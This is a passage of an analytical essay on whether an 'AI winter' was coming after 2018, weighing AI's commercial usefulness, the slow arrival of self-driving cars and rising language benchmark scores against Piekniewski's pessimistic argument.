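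Kautz said there was now a worse danger, though he did not say this one had passed. AI "now works well enough" for people to use it against human freedom and dignity, and some were already doing so. He therefore accepted premise 2 of the reply but thought it was partly bad news. The premise is still a reason to expect funding, because somebody will pay for a surveillance system that works, even if the people under surveillance dislike it. But his explanation of the earlier winters does not fit premise 1, because hype and a narrow focus can bring down a useful technology, as happened with the expert systems of his second summer.

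### Piekniewski's answer of June 2018

Piekniewski encountered this reply within days of his first post. In his follow-up of 6 June 2018, he called it "the main line of defense against the AI winter" and answered it under the heading "Applications stupid!"

He first disputed how many applications deep learning had to boast about. He granted that it had real uses in image search, speech recognition and "perhaps surveillance", and he expected style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting, to make Photoshop better. But all of these applications were almost three years old. He had attended a session on deep learning applications at a leading machine learning conference in Sydney and found it "superbly underwhelming".

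His main argument, which doesn't depend on any of that, was that a winter would come if returns fell short of what investors expected. He wrote that "it actually does not matter how much money AI brings today". Suppose investors put $10 billion into an industry hoping to get $50 billion back, and it returns $15 billion. The industry has paying customers and has made a profit, but many of its investors will feel they made a mistake and won't invest in it again.

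He then applied this to self-driving cars, the main focus of AI investment, which made economic sense only if they were truly autonomous. If a car needs a safety driver or someone watching it from a remote office, the company still has to pay that person's wages. If the cars failed, as he expected, success in speech recognition could not make up for it.

Hinton's phone example and LeCun's remark about Google and Facebook don't answer Piekniewski's argument. Both show that AI brings in revenue, which Piekniewski had already said was beside the point. Ng came closer, because he was talking about growth. But even Ng explained the earlier winters by saying that the value AI created had been "vastly less than expected", so he was comparing AI's value with expectations, as Piekniewski did.

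Piekniewski's argument wrongly assumes that all investors have the same expectations. A venture fund that backs a self-driving car startup needs the cars to work. Google was already getting a return from deep learning in its search engine and phones, so it would have had no reason to give up on the technology even if the fund lost everything.

Piekniewski almost admitted as much. In the same post he predicted that Waymo could deploy its cars only "at a massive loss", but that Google could "probably" afford to keep paying for a while. He expected the project to last another ten years unless one of its cars killed somebody. That expectation weakens his forecast of an AI winter. If one of the richest companies in the world will fund driverless cars at a loss for a decade, disappointment with them is unlikely to make it stop funding its other AI work.

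### XCON and the winter that followed it

Expert systems had spread widely before the last winter, so asking whether they were useful tests premise 1. At least one was useful. Digital Equipment Corporation sold minicomputers in many configurations and used an expert system called R1, later XCON, to make sure that every order contained parts that worked together. Each rule specified an action to take when an order met some condition, for example when it included a part that needed a cable and no cable was listed. Starting from the order, the program kept applying whichever rules fitted until the configuration was complete. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes R1 as an often cited early success.

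XCON was one of several expert systems in use at large companies. IBM, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors also built them for their own use, but the winter still came.

Besides brittle rules and the cost of upkeep, Senator blames the systems' inability to learn and the fact that many solved the wrong part of the problem. A program that diagnosed diseases didn't save doctors much time, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. Separately, cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the special computers that companies sold for AI.

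In 1989 AAAI started a conference that accepted only applications already in use. Senator counted eight papers out of 21 with "expert" in the title in 1991, in the middle of the winter, and five out of 16 in 1994. Over the same years expert systems disappeared from the titles at AAAI's main research conference. So companies were still putting expert systems to work after researchers had moved on. Rule-based processing eventually became a feature of ordinary database software such as Oracle's, where it no longer helped AI's reputation.

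Useful technology can therefore survive an AI winter without preventing it. Drew McDermott partly foresaw this in 1984, in a warning that Melanie Mitchell quotes in her lecture slides. He imagined that after a collapse "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". According to Senator, people did this, and asked for money for "machine intelligence" or "decision support". AI's bad reputation also lasted. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that people still worried about a winter when she was president of AAAI, from 1993 to 1995.

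### The neural networks that read cheques

Hinton and LeCun had lived through a lean period for neural networks. Hinton told Ford that by the late 1980s back-propagation had several "moderately impressive applications", including recognising handwritten digits and predicting credit card fraud. He and its other supporters had expected it to be amazing and probably oversold it, but it was "just pretty good". In the early 1990s other methods did better on small datasets and needed less fiddling, and the machine learning community lost interest.

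LeCun had meanwhile developed a handwriting reader at Bell Labs that banks came to use widely for reading cheques. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers abandoned neural networks for about ten years from the mid-1990s, despite evidence that they worked. Anyone who paid in a cheque during those years might have used a neural network without knowing it. This was about the closest 1990s equivalent to Hinton's cellphone, but such everyday use did not stop researchers from neglecting neural networks for a decade.

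So Premise 1 is false as it stands. Hinton himself says that in the 1980s people expected great things and AI didn't do things "as great as they hoped". A better premise would be that earlier winters came when AI was less useful than its funders had hoped. But that premise supports Piekniewski as much as it supports Hinton, and the reply then works only if hopes in 2018 were more modest, or AI much more useful, than before the earlier winters.

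### What was different in 2018

Deep learning was much more useful than the expert systems of the 1980s had been. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a writer who worked closely with AI vendors in that decade recalls that the expert systems business "never grew to be very large" and received more attention than it deserved. XCON was very useful for processing orders, but only at one company, Digital Equipment. By LeCun's account, Google and Facebook were built around deep learning, and hundreds of millions of people used their products every day. Digital Equipment could have gone back to checking orders by hand, slowly and at some cost, but Google could not have translated web pages by hand.

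Updating an expert system also meant having someone rewrite its rules, whereas engineers can retrain a neural network on new data. Hinton liked to add that the method "scales", meaning that it improves with more data and faster computers. Deep learning systems needed maintenance too, but the work did not grow with the number of rules specialists wrote.

The source of the money had also changed, which may have been the most important difference. In the 1980s governments paid for much of the research, through America's Strategic Computing Initiative and Japan's Fifth Generation project, and research laboratories were the main buyers of the special computers, so a few officials could do a lot of damage by changing their minds. By 2018 the leading laboratories belonged to some of the most profitable companies in the world. The Batch's own example was DeepMind, which had cost Alphabet $570 million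 as of 2018. Some observers saw that bill as a warning, but it could equally show that Alphabet was rich enough to fund research that was far from profitable.

Private funders, though, tend to want results quickly, while a government programme can run for several years before anyone asks about commercial results. In the AIhub conversation, Hanson, who had spent decades in the corporate world, said people there have to respond to results much more quickly than academics do. Thomas Dietterich reported that a colleague in industry worried about whether "corporate funding cycles" would last long enough for new projects to succeed.

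The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from premise 3. A company that depends on a technology has to pay to keep it running, but it doesn't have to pay for research into the next one. Factories depend on electricity, for example, but few employ physicists. Bengio told Communications of the ACM that existing techniques had "many years of industrial and scientific application ahead of them". He was probably right, but a cautious finance director could read that as a reason to close the laboratory and hire more engineers. The reply explains how Google and Facebook could afford to do both research and engineering, but not why they chose to.

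### Why companies kept paying

By September 2021, events seemed to support the reply. Vanian (2021) reported in the Fortune article *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* that businesses had not given up on AI, even though it had progressed more slowly than people expected in 2016. Littman, who had been cautious the year before, now thought the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter". He gave computer vision as an example, saying "It's like literally working better."

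The same article suggests that usefulness was only part of the reason. Russ Altman, a bioengineer and computer scientist at Stanford, said that chief executives had told the technology officers of every biomedical and biotech company that they needed an AI strategy, and that some executives "can't spell A.I." Such executives were acting more from fear of being left behind than from any calculation of what speech recognition had earned, and Vanian expected them to keep spending in the hope that AI would pay off later. This spending depended on expectations as much as investment in self-driving cars did, and Piekniewski's argument applies fully to it, although in this case the expectations did not collapse.

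Later investment had even less to do with the products Hinton had in mind. Senator attributes the current boom mostly to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and counted the papers at AAAI's main conference that named them in the title. The count was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. In the years after 2018, when self-driving cars were late and no chatbot was worth paying for, speech recognition and photo search probably helped sustain the field. But they were not what investors were buying in 2025, when corporate investment in AI reached a record.

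Nobody could have predicted those chatbots from the fact that phones recognised speech. A working product shows that researchers have solved the problem it was built for, but it is little evidence of whether they can solve the next one. Dean told Ford that a typical machine learning system of the time was very good at the one thing it had been trained for and "can't do anything else". More such systems would have brought in more revenue without making any of them more general.

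The people who gave this reply mostly understood that. Ng told Ford that he saw no specific progress towards artificial general intelligence and wanted everyone to lower their expectations of it. LeCun said in 2019 that "we need new paradigms", and that researchers lacked even the basic scientific principles for an assistant that could answer any question. Hinton was sure that deep learning was not a bubble, but when Ford asked him when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person, he guessed between 10 and 100 years and saw only a very small chance of it before the end of the next decade. He also expected reasoning to take "quite a long time". Eight years later, as AIhub reported, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-aided proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

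## The reply that self-driving cars were slow for reasons of their own

Piekniewski thought self-driving cars were failing because of deep learning itself (premise 2 of the winter argument) and that other products would run into the same weakness (premise 3). Several researchers instead attributed most of the trouble to the difficulties of driving. A car company has to build a great deal around its neural networks, and its product has to be far more reliable than a photo app. If these researchers were right, the delays in self-driving cars are poor evidence about the rest of AI.

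Deployment lag is the time between a method working in research and its reliable use in a product. From outside, a long lag looks the same as stalled research, because no product appears in either case. People inside the company can tell the difference by how many mistakes their best system makes. If research has stalled, the number stays about the same from one year to the next. During a deployment lag it keeps falling, but is still too high for anyone to sell the product.

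Thomas Dietterich, Yann LeCun and Andrew Moore each gave part of this reply between 2018 and 2020, but nobody set it out in full at the time. Only Dietterich was discussing AI winters when he gave his part. Moore was explaining why he was pessimistic about self-driving cars.

### Twenty years of speech software

In the AIhub conversation of March 2020, Dietterich passed on a comparison from an unnamed colleague in industry. When Google applied deep learning to speech recognition, its engineers already had 20 years' experience with speech signals. They could add the new method to existing software, and "it just killed the problem". When the management of such a company asks for a self-driving car, the engineers have no experience of the problem and no existing software to build on, so they take much longer to contribute anything useful.

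A speech recogniser of the time had one component that matched sounds to units of speech and others that turned those units into likely words. Engineers could replace the first component with a neural network and keep the rest, along with their recordings and their ways of counting errors. But a company new to self-driving cars had to develop sensors, maps, ways to predict what other road users would do, and a way of testing all of it, while also training the networks.

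The colleague was also saying that early success raises expectations. A company will probably try deep learning first on something it knows well. When that succeeds quickly, its managers expect the next project to go as fast. If so, the success of speech recognition caused some of the disappointment with self-driving cars.

Dietterich added that machine learning is only one component of a larger system, and that engineers have to keep the whole system working "as the world changes". He thought most of the innovation in this work was happening in industry, and that it was hard to extract academic puzzles from it. That makes progress hard to judge from outside. Piekniewski had looked at new papers and at Andrew Ng's tweets, and he would have learned little from either about whether a car company's testing software was improving.

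The comparison fits newcomers better than it fits Waymo, the leader, so lack of experience can't fully explain the slow progress. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, well before the deep learning boom, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By March 2020 the project, which had become Waymo, was about eleven years old and still offered driverless rides only in part of Phoenix. The speech engineers had needed 20 years, but they spent most of that time on a product that people could already use, and Waymo's engineers had not.

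Not everyone in the debate accepted this reply. Oskar von Stryk, a roboticist at Darmstadt, held a mild form of premise 2. He thought researchers could already see some of deep learning's limits, and that "combining approaches will be essential" for problems such as self-driving cars.

### LeCun on how fields come to rely on learning

LeCun gave his account in *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman told him that Elon Musk was confident that deep learning and large amounts of data could solve driving, and asked what he thought. LeCun made a much weaker claim than Musk's, saying that deep learning was "obviously part of the solution".

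LeCun based his case for patience on history, in remarks that AI Podcast Clips presents on their own as *Yann LeCun on Autonomous Driving*. He said that engineers working on such problems first build everything by hand. Later they use a little learning and surround it with a lot of engineering to handle unusual cases and set limits, "because the learning system is not perfect". As the technology improves, they rely on learning more and more. LeCun said that character recognition and speech recognition had developed this way, followed by computer vision and language, and he expected driving to do the same.

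Waymo, his example of the middle stage, limited what its networks could get wrong. It operated in a small area of Phoenix with wide roads and good weather. It fitted its cars with lidar, which measures distances with laser light and was too expensive for ordinary cars. It also made a complete three-dimensional map of the area, so the perception system had to handle only "moving objects and construction" and anything else that wasn't on the map.

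Some of the critics' evidence looks different on this account. Russell Brandom had reported in 2018 that many companies were mixing hand-written rules back into their systems. LeCun would have seen this as normal for a field at this stage rather than as a retreat from deep learning. Nvidia's end-to-end car, whose poor record Piekniewski had cited, looks like an attempt to skip this stage.

The account has two weaknesses. LeCun gave no dates, so driving could stay in the middle stage for 40 years without proving him wrong. And most of his examples involve recognizing things such as letters or sounds, while a driver also has to act among people who respond to what the driver does. Success at reading letters isn't much evidence that a system can do that. LeCun seems to have been aware of this, because he thought the long-term solution might need new methods. Still, we can partly check his forecast.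 If he was right, the learned share of the system should grow and the cars should start driving outside the small, sunny areas they are limited to.

LeCun had less to gain here than when he vouched for deep learning's revenue, since Facebook wasn't building cars. He had also been wary of the industry's schedules when he spoke to Martin Ford in 2018. Ford was also wary, and in his introduction to the Packt book he complained that careful analysis of AI had become mixed up with hype. He listed fully autonomous cars on the roads "in just a few years" among the things "we are told".

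### Why reliability takes so long

Moore discussed how good a driverless car has to be when Kara Swisher interviewed him in August 2018 for The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018). He estimated that developers would need to cut interventions by safety drivers by more than 60 per cent every year to reach "99.9999 percent safety" in the early 2020s. Popular Science quoted him as saying he did not believe that things were "progressing anywhere near that fast".

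A target of 99.9999 per cent allows one failure in a million, whether one counts miles, trips or single decisions. Suppose a car now fails once in 100. Its failures have to fall 10,000-fold. If engineers remove a fraction *r* of the failures each year, the fraction left after *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and they reach the target when

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 1/10,000, which gives *n* = 4 / −log₁₀(1 − *r*).

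At a yearly cut of 60 per cent, the car would need 4 divided by 0.398, or about 10 years. At 20 per cent, it would need 4 divided by 0.097, or about 41 years. In some years the actual cut was in single digits, and at 9 per cent a year the car would need 98 years.

| Years of work | Failures if engineers cut 60% a year | Failures if engineers cut 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
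| 5 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 305 |
| 10 | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 20 | target already reached | 1 in 8,700 |
| 41 | target already reached | 1 in 940,000 |

After cutting its failure rate by 60 per cent a year for five years, the company has reduced failures almost a hundredfold. It still can't remove the driver, because one failure in 9,800 is about a hundred times too many. The public sees a person behind the wheel in the ninth year, just as in the first, and could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

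Progress at the same rate would be easier to see in a translation tool. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page can tolerate one bad sentence in ten, so a company can release the tool early, and its users will notice when the bad sentences fall to one in 100. The absence of driverless cars in 2018 was therefore compatible with either rapid progress or none. Telling the two apart required knowing how fast the failures were falling, but most of Piekniewski's evidence about Uber, Nvidia and Tesla described how bad the cars were at one time.

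Moore's own figures imply a smaller gap than the one in the example. The early 2020s were four or five years away, and cutting failures by 60 per cent a year for that long reduces them by a factor of about 40 to 100. At 20 per cent a year, the same reduction takes 16 to 21 years, which would put the cars' arrival between 2034 and 2039. But Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025.

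One reason is that a company can choose where to drive. If the quiet part of a city is a hundred times easier than the average American road, a company whose cars improve by 20 per cent a year saves about 20 years by starting there. The other is that some failures don't matter much. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports figures from California's regulator showing that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter. By this measure the cars are far from one failure in a million. But a car that stops and asks for help is usually just a nuisance. Waymo could begin its service once the dangerous failures were rare, so Moore's arithmetic should apply only to those.

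A company also has to show that those failures are rare, which takes a long time for purely statistical reasons. The United States has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven. Cars that were exactly that dangerous would still have a 5 per cent chance of going 300 million miles without a death, so a company needs about that many miles with no deaths before it can be 95 per cent confident that its cars are safer. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and in October 2026 Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, had already argued for ways of measuring safety other than comparing cars with human drivers. Crashes that cause injuries, for example, are much more common than deaths,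 so counting them gives an answer sooner.

The statistical problem is the best support for the idea that self-driving cars were slow to arrive for reasons of their own, because it doesn't depend on deep learning. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would need just as many test miles. The makers of a speech recogniser, by contrast, can measure its error rate by playing it a few thousand recordings.

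### Edge cases as evidence about deep learning

Moore's point that driving requires a very low failure rate doesn't explain why failures fell by 20 per cent a year instead of 60. The reason may well lie in deep learning.

Suppose a network can handle only situations close to its training examples. Engineers deal with the common situations first, and failures fall quickly. The remaining edge cases are each rare and unlike the others. Training the car to handle a mattress in the road doesn't help it handle a loose horse. The engineers have to find these cases more or less one at a time, so each year's work removes a smaller share of them. Under this assumption, one would expect figures about as disappointing as those in Popular Science.

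Eleanor Cummins, who wrote that article, made a similar argument. In her example, a network trained on photographs of house cats will recognise other house cats, but its training won't help it recognise a lion. She thought this kind of failure posed "a fundamental problem" for self-driving cars. Gary Marcus's experiment with even numbers had shown the same weakness in 1997.

If this explanation is right, the delay is evidence about deep learning after all. Networks that read medical scans or answer customers' questions will also meet rare cases, so anyone who says driving is special because it is full of surprises has to explain why hospitals and call centres are not.

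LeCun conceded much of this in the same interview where he explained why self-driving cars were at an early stage. He said the best methods of learning by trial and error needed about 80 hours of training to play Atari games as well as a person does after 15 minutes. A car trained this way would have to "kill thousands of pedestrians" and run off cliffs several times before it learned to avoid doing so. Most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours without crashing. LeCun concluded that "there is something missing", namely a model of the world good enough to predict, for example, that a car driven off a cliff will fall. He was using driving to illustrate a weakness of machine learning in general, and he disagreed with the pessimists mainly about whether researchers could fix it.

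IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* extends the objection to chatbots. Cars from many manufacturers sometimes brake hard for no obvious reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. Experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely, but the cause of the braking is still unknown. Large language models can likewise reply differently when a user changes only the word order of a request. The resemblance is suggestive, but without an explanation for the braking, nobody can say that the two faults have the same cause.

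Waymo's trouble with roadworks is better evidence. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. That recall was in June 2026. Waymo returned to the freeways at the end of July, after a break of more than two months, but it had not solved the problem. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that the department called them an "imminent hazard" and that the company paused its freeway rides nationwide. LeCun had named construction as one of the few things a map could not take care of.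 Seven years and more than 200 million miles later, Waymo, the most experienced company in the business, still couldn't be sure that its cars would stay out of a closed lane.

### What other tasks could show

Progress on tasks that tolerate errors, such as translation, search and conversation, could distinguish between the two explanations. If self-driving cars were late because driving allows almost no mistakes, performance on these tasks should have kept improving, whereas it should have levelled off if the edge cases in driving were a symptom of a general limit of deep learning.

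The improvement also has to include unfamiliar cases. A translation system could get better at ordinary sentences for years and still fail on unusual ones, which is roughly what Marcus would have predicted. GPT-3 provided evidence of this broader improvement in 2020, because it could take on new tasks after seeing only a few examples. Scores on language tests had been rising quickly before that, but it was harder to tell how much of the gain would carry over to new situations.

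In October 2022 Fortune declared a winter for self-driving cars, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both the cars and the chatbot used deep learning, but they fared very differently. This is strong evidence that trouble with self-driving cars did not imply a winter for the whole field.

The reply doesn't show that the weakness was peculiar to cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", meaning they produce false answers. He pointed out that a car has no refresh button, whereas someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again within seconds. Premise 3 was therefore half right. Deep learning's other uses did share the weakness, but most of them could tolerate it, and Piekniewski's argument required it to be fatal to them too.

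LeCun had also given a technical reason why AI might progress faster on language. A system that predicts a missing word can give a probability to each of about 100,000 possible words. Video has far too many possible next moments to list, and a system that has to make a single prediction produces a blurred average of them. The same general approach could therefore work much better on text than on the moving scenes a car has to deal with.

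Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes getting driverless cars onto the road by relying more on deep learning, which also suggests that deep learning was not the obstacle. The industry used to rely on separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models that learn from the data what is relevant instead of depending on "brittle human priors".

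Two of its methods address edge cases directly. One is simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other cars don't react, so an engineer can't find out what would have happened if the car had swerved. Reactive simulation lets Waymo test events too rare to wait for on the road, and lets a car learn from its mistakes without the thousands of pedestrian deaths LeCun described. It also weakens premise 4 of the winter argument, that only games could generate practice data on such a scale.

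The other method uses models that handle both images and language, which Waymo trains with Google's Gemini. These models give the car hints about situations far outside its usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. They are too slow to steer the car, so faster networks do that. Progress on tasks that tolerate errors has begun to help with driving, where errors are dangerous.

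Waymo still does not rely on learning alone. It keeps its lidar, radar and detailed maps, and a separate safety system, itself partly learned, checks every planned path against traffic laws and the limits of physics. Thirumalai said that a single network running from sensors to steering did not meet the company's safety standard. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such a network can be safe enough. Waymo has an obvious interest in calling its rivals' approach unsafe, but it also has the most driverless miles and says it has tried the same tools.

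The people who attributed the delay to the particular difficulties of driving were largely right about the cars. Their explanation removed one reason to expect a winter but gave no reason to expect progress, so someone in 2020 could have accepted all of it and still thought that language systems were about to stall. It also didn't address whether companies would keep funding the work. Dietterich's colleague, who thought that cars would simply take longer than speech, worried that companies would give up before they had finished.

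### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, and Hubbard puts its rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week in September 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) found that, over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The service is still expensive and restricted. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that even before the November suspension, Waymo's cars used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Tesla, which relies on cameras and a single end-to-end network, is far behind. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported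 that the company announced its millionth mile without a supervisor in early September. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December, though Kothari could not establish whether that total included supervised ones. LeCun was right about the direction. Learned models do more of the driving than they did in 2019, and the cars have spread far beyond Phoenix. But Waymo, which calls its separate safety check "non-negotiable", still surrounds its networks with maps, extra sensors and fixed limits, much as he described.

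## The reply from rising benchmark scores

The special difficulties of driving could explain why the cars were late, but they left open whether research itself had slowed. The most direct evidence on that came from benchmarks. The argument from them is short:

1. If deep learning research had stalled, the best benchmark scores would have levelled off.
2. In 2018 and 2019 the best scores were still rising, especially on tests of language.
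3. Research had therefore not stalled.

Researchers who cited rising benchmark scores disputed premise 1 of the winter argument, that progress had already slowed, but not the other four. Their evidence was better than Piekniewski's evidence for that premise, because a test score measures what a system can do, at least on that test, whereas the number of tweets Andrew Ng writes in a day mostly reflects his own habits.

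Many of the people who supplied the evidence weren't arguing about AI winters. The AI Index, an annual report that began at Stanford University, collected scores from many tests. Its 2018 edition included the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Between April and November 2018, the best score on the challenge's harder questions rose from 27 to 42 per cent. The 2019 AI Index described progress on broad language tests as remarkably rapid, but added that systems still did less well on tasks that required reasoning.

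The 2019 edition also reported that the time needed to train a large image classifier on rented computers had fallen from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019. Faster training is useful to engineers, but it doesn't answer premise 1, because reaching the same score sooner doesn't show that the networks can do anything new. In his first post, Piekniewski had already granted that engineers could now train AlexNet "in minutes rather than days", but asked whether a network a thousand times bigger would be qualitatively better, and thought it wouldn't.

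### Ruder's "ImageNet moment"

In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder (2018) made the boldest claim about language, that research on it was about to change as much as image recognition had after AlexNet's victory in 2012. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The Gradient, an online magazine, published the essay on 8 July 2018, six weeks after Piekniewski's first post.

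Since 2013, researchers had usually started a language network with ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. The vectors filled in only the first layer, so the rest of the network had to learn its task from scratch, and on most tasks with little training data they improved results by just two or three percentage points. For three new systems, ELMo, ULMFiT and the OpenAI transformer (the forerunner of GPT-2), researchers instead trained the whole network in advance on ordinary text. Ruder compared word vectors to an image network that starts out able to detect only edges, and the new systems to one that can already detect shapes and objects.

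Ruder reported that ELMo often did 10 to 20 per cent better than the best earlier systems on widely studied benchmarks. The number of benchmarks matters more than the size of the gain, because a trick that exploits a quirk of one test is unlikely to work on question answering, text classification and several other tasks at once. A single method that raises all those scores is therefore good evidence of real progress.

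He also predicted that within a year people working on language would routinely download trained language models, as vision researchers already did with networks trained on ImageNet. He was right. That autumn Google released BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, and researchers around the world began building on it.

Ruder's title was triumphant, but he warned that some systems did well on language tests through "superficial pattern matching". In one popular test, a system reads two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences tended to add a "not" to create a contradiction, and to leave out details such as gender or number to create a sentence that followed from the first. A system that used these cues could get about 67 per cent right without reading the first sentence, compared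 with about a third by guessing. Jia and Liang's irrelevant sentences, which Marcus had cited, exposed a similar weakness. So a language score could rise partly because systems had become better at finding such cues.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In April 2018 a group led from New York University released GLUE, which combined nine language tasks into one score out of 100. In some tasks, a system had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was favourable, or whether two questions meant the same thing. The researchers wanted to reward systems that could do many things, and they also estimated how well people did. When the best systems passed that estimate after little more than a year, much the same group replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, which had eight harder tasks.

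| Date | Test | System | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GLUE | OpenAI transformer | 72.8 | 87.1 |
| October 2018 | GLUE | BERT (Google) | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| June 2019 | GLUE | XLNet (Carnegie Mellon and Google) | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| May 2019 | SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| October 2019 | SuperGLUE | T5 (Google) | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| January 2021 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa (Microsoft) | 90.3 | 89.8 |

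These figures are hard to reconcile with premise 1. When Verena Rieser told the BBC in January 2020 that there was a general feeling of plateau, the best SuperGLUE score had risen by more than 17 points in eight months. Neither test measures conversation, which is Rieser's field, but the systems that raised the scores were closely related to the later chatbots.

The human baselines deserve less weight than they received at the time. They came from paid online workers with a short introduction to each task, so a system that scored higher had not matched a careful reader. Systems also beat the baselines on only a handful of narrow tasks. Rising scores are still evidence of progress, even if the human baselines are too low.

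### The flattening of ImageNet scores

Piekniewski's best evidence for a slowdown came from image recognition. In his May 2018 post he called ImageNet "effectively solved" but added that "this does not mean that vision is solved". He took OpenAI's graph of computing power to show that image networks improved little beyond about ten times AlexNet's compute.

The scores largely support Piekniewski. The usual ImageNet measure, top-5 accuracy, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The best entry in the annual competition scored 89 per cent in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2014, and the best model of 2018 scored 96 per cent. Accuracy therefore rose four points in one year, then only three over the next four years. But Piekniewski exaggerated when he wrote that "essentially AlexNet solved ImageNet". With only one guess, AlexNet was right 56.5 per cent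 of the time and the best model of 2018 82.9 per cent.

Benchmark scores must flatten as they near the top of the scale. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer distinguish between systems. Going from 93 to 96 per cent removes more than 40 per cent of the remaining errors, but the change is barely visible on a graph. A saturated benchmark can't show whether research has stopped or is continuing on problems outside it.

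Piekniewski was therefore right that image scores had levelled off, and the people impressed by language scores were right that those were climbing. But premise 1 is about deep learning as a whole, so large gains in language are enough to refute it. Piekniewski said little about language. He mentioned machine translation, but conceded that Google's had become "arguably better".

### A second test set for CIFAR-10

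A more serious objection was that the scores might be misleading. A test should use problems that are new to the system, but by 2018 researchers had been reusing the same test images for years. Suppose a team tries a hundred versions of a network and publishes the one that scores best. Part of its lead will come from luck with those images. The next team starts from the published version and does the same. After enough rounds, scores could keep climbing while the networks got no better at recognising new images. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set, or data snooping.

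*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect in one of the most heavily used benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers train models on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. The makers of CIFAR-10 had taken the pictures from a pool of 80 million, so Recht and colleagues could build a second test set from the same pool in the same way.

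The researchers traced each original picture to the search keyword that had produced it. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, was "stealth bomber". They kept the same mix of keywords in the new set, since a different mix might be easier or harder to classify. One researcher chose about 9,000 candidates by following the original instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. They then removed near-copies and drew a final set of about 2,000. They did not run any network on the new pictures until the set was complete.

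All 30 models tested did worse on the new pictures. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used designs, fell from about 93 per cent to about 85 per cent. The best model's accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 93 per cent.

The paper is dated 4 June 2018, and two days later Piekniewski put it first in his list of recent failures. He saw it as demonstrating data snooping, which he thought the field "constantly ignored". He explained that an unbiased score requires test data that nobody has used before.

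He was right about the statistics but wrong about the study. If data snooping had produced the high scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of selection. In fact they tended to lose the least. The accuracy of a model on the new test was roughly

new accuracy = 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.5 percentage points.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.6 points on the new one. The best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points to 8, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues wrote that their results "show no signs of such overfitting".

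Recht and colleagues then had to explain why every model had lost accuracy. Luck in drawing the 2,000 pictures could account for little more than one point. About 800 of the original test pictures were near-copies of training pictures, but this had inflated the old scores by at most one point. Adjusting a VGG network's settings for the new test recovered 0.6 points. Adding half the new pictures to its training data helped even less, which suggests that the new pictures weren't very different from the old ones. People could also recognise the pictures that most of the networks got wrong. They concluded that some small difference between the two sets was enough to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 8 points.

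### The same experiment with ImageNet

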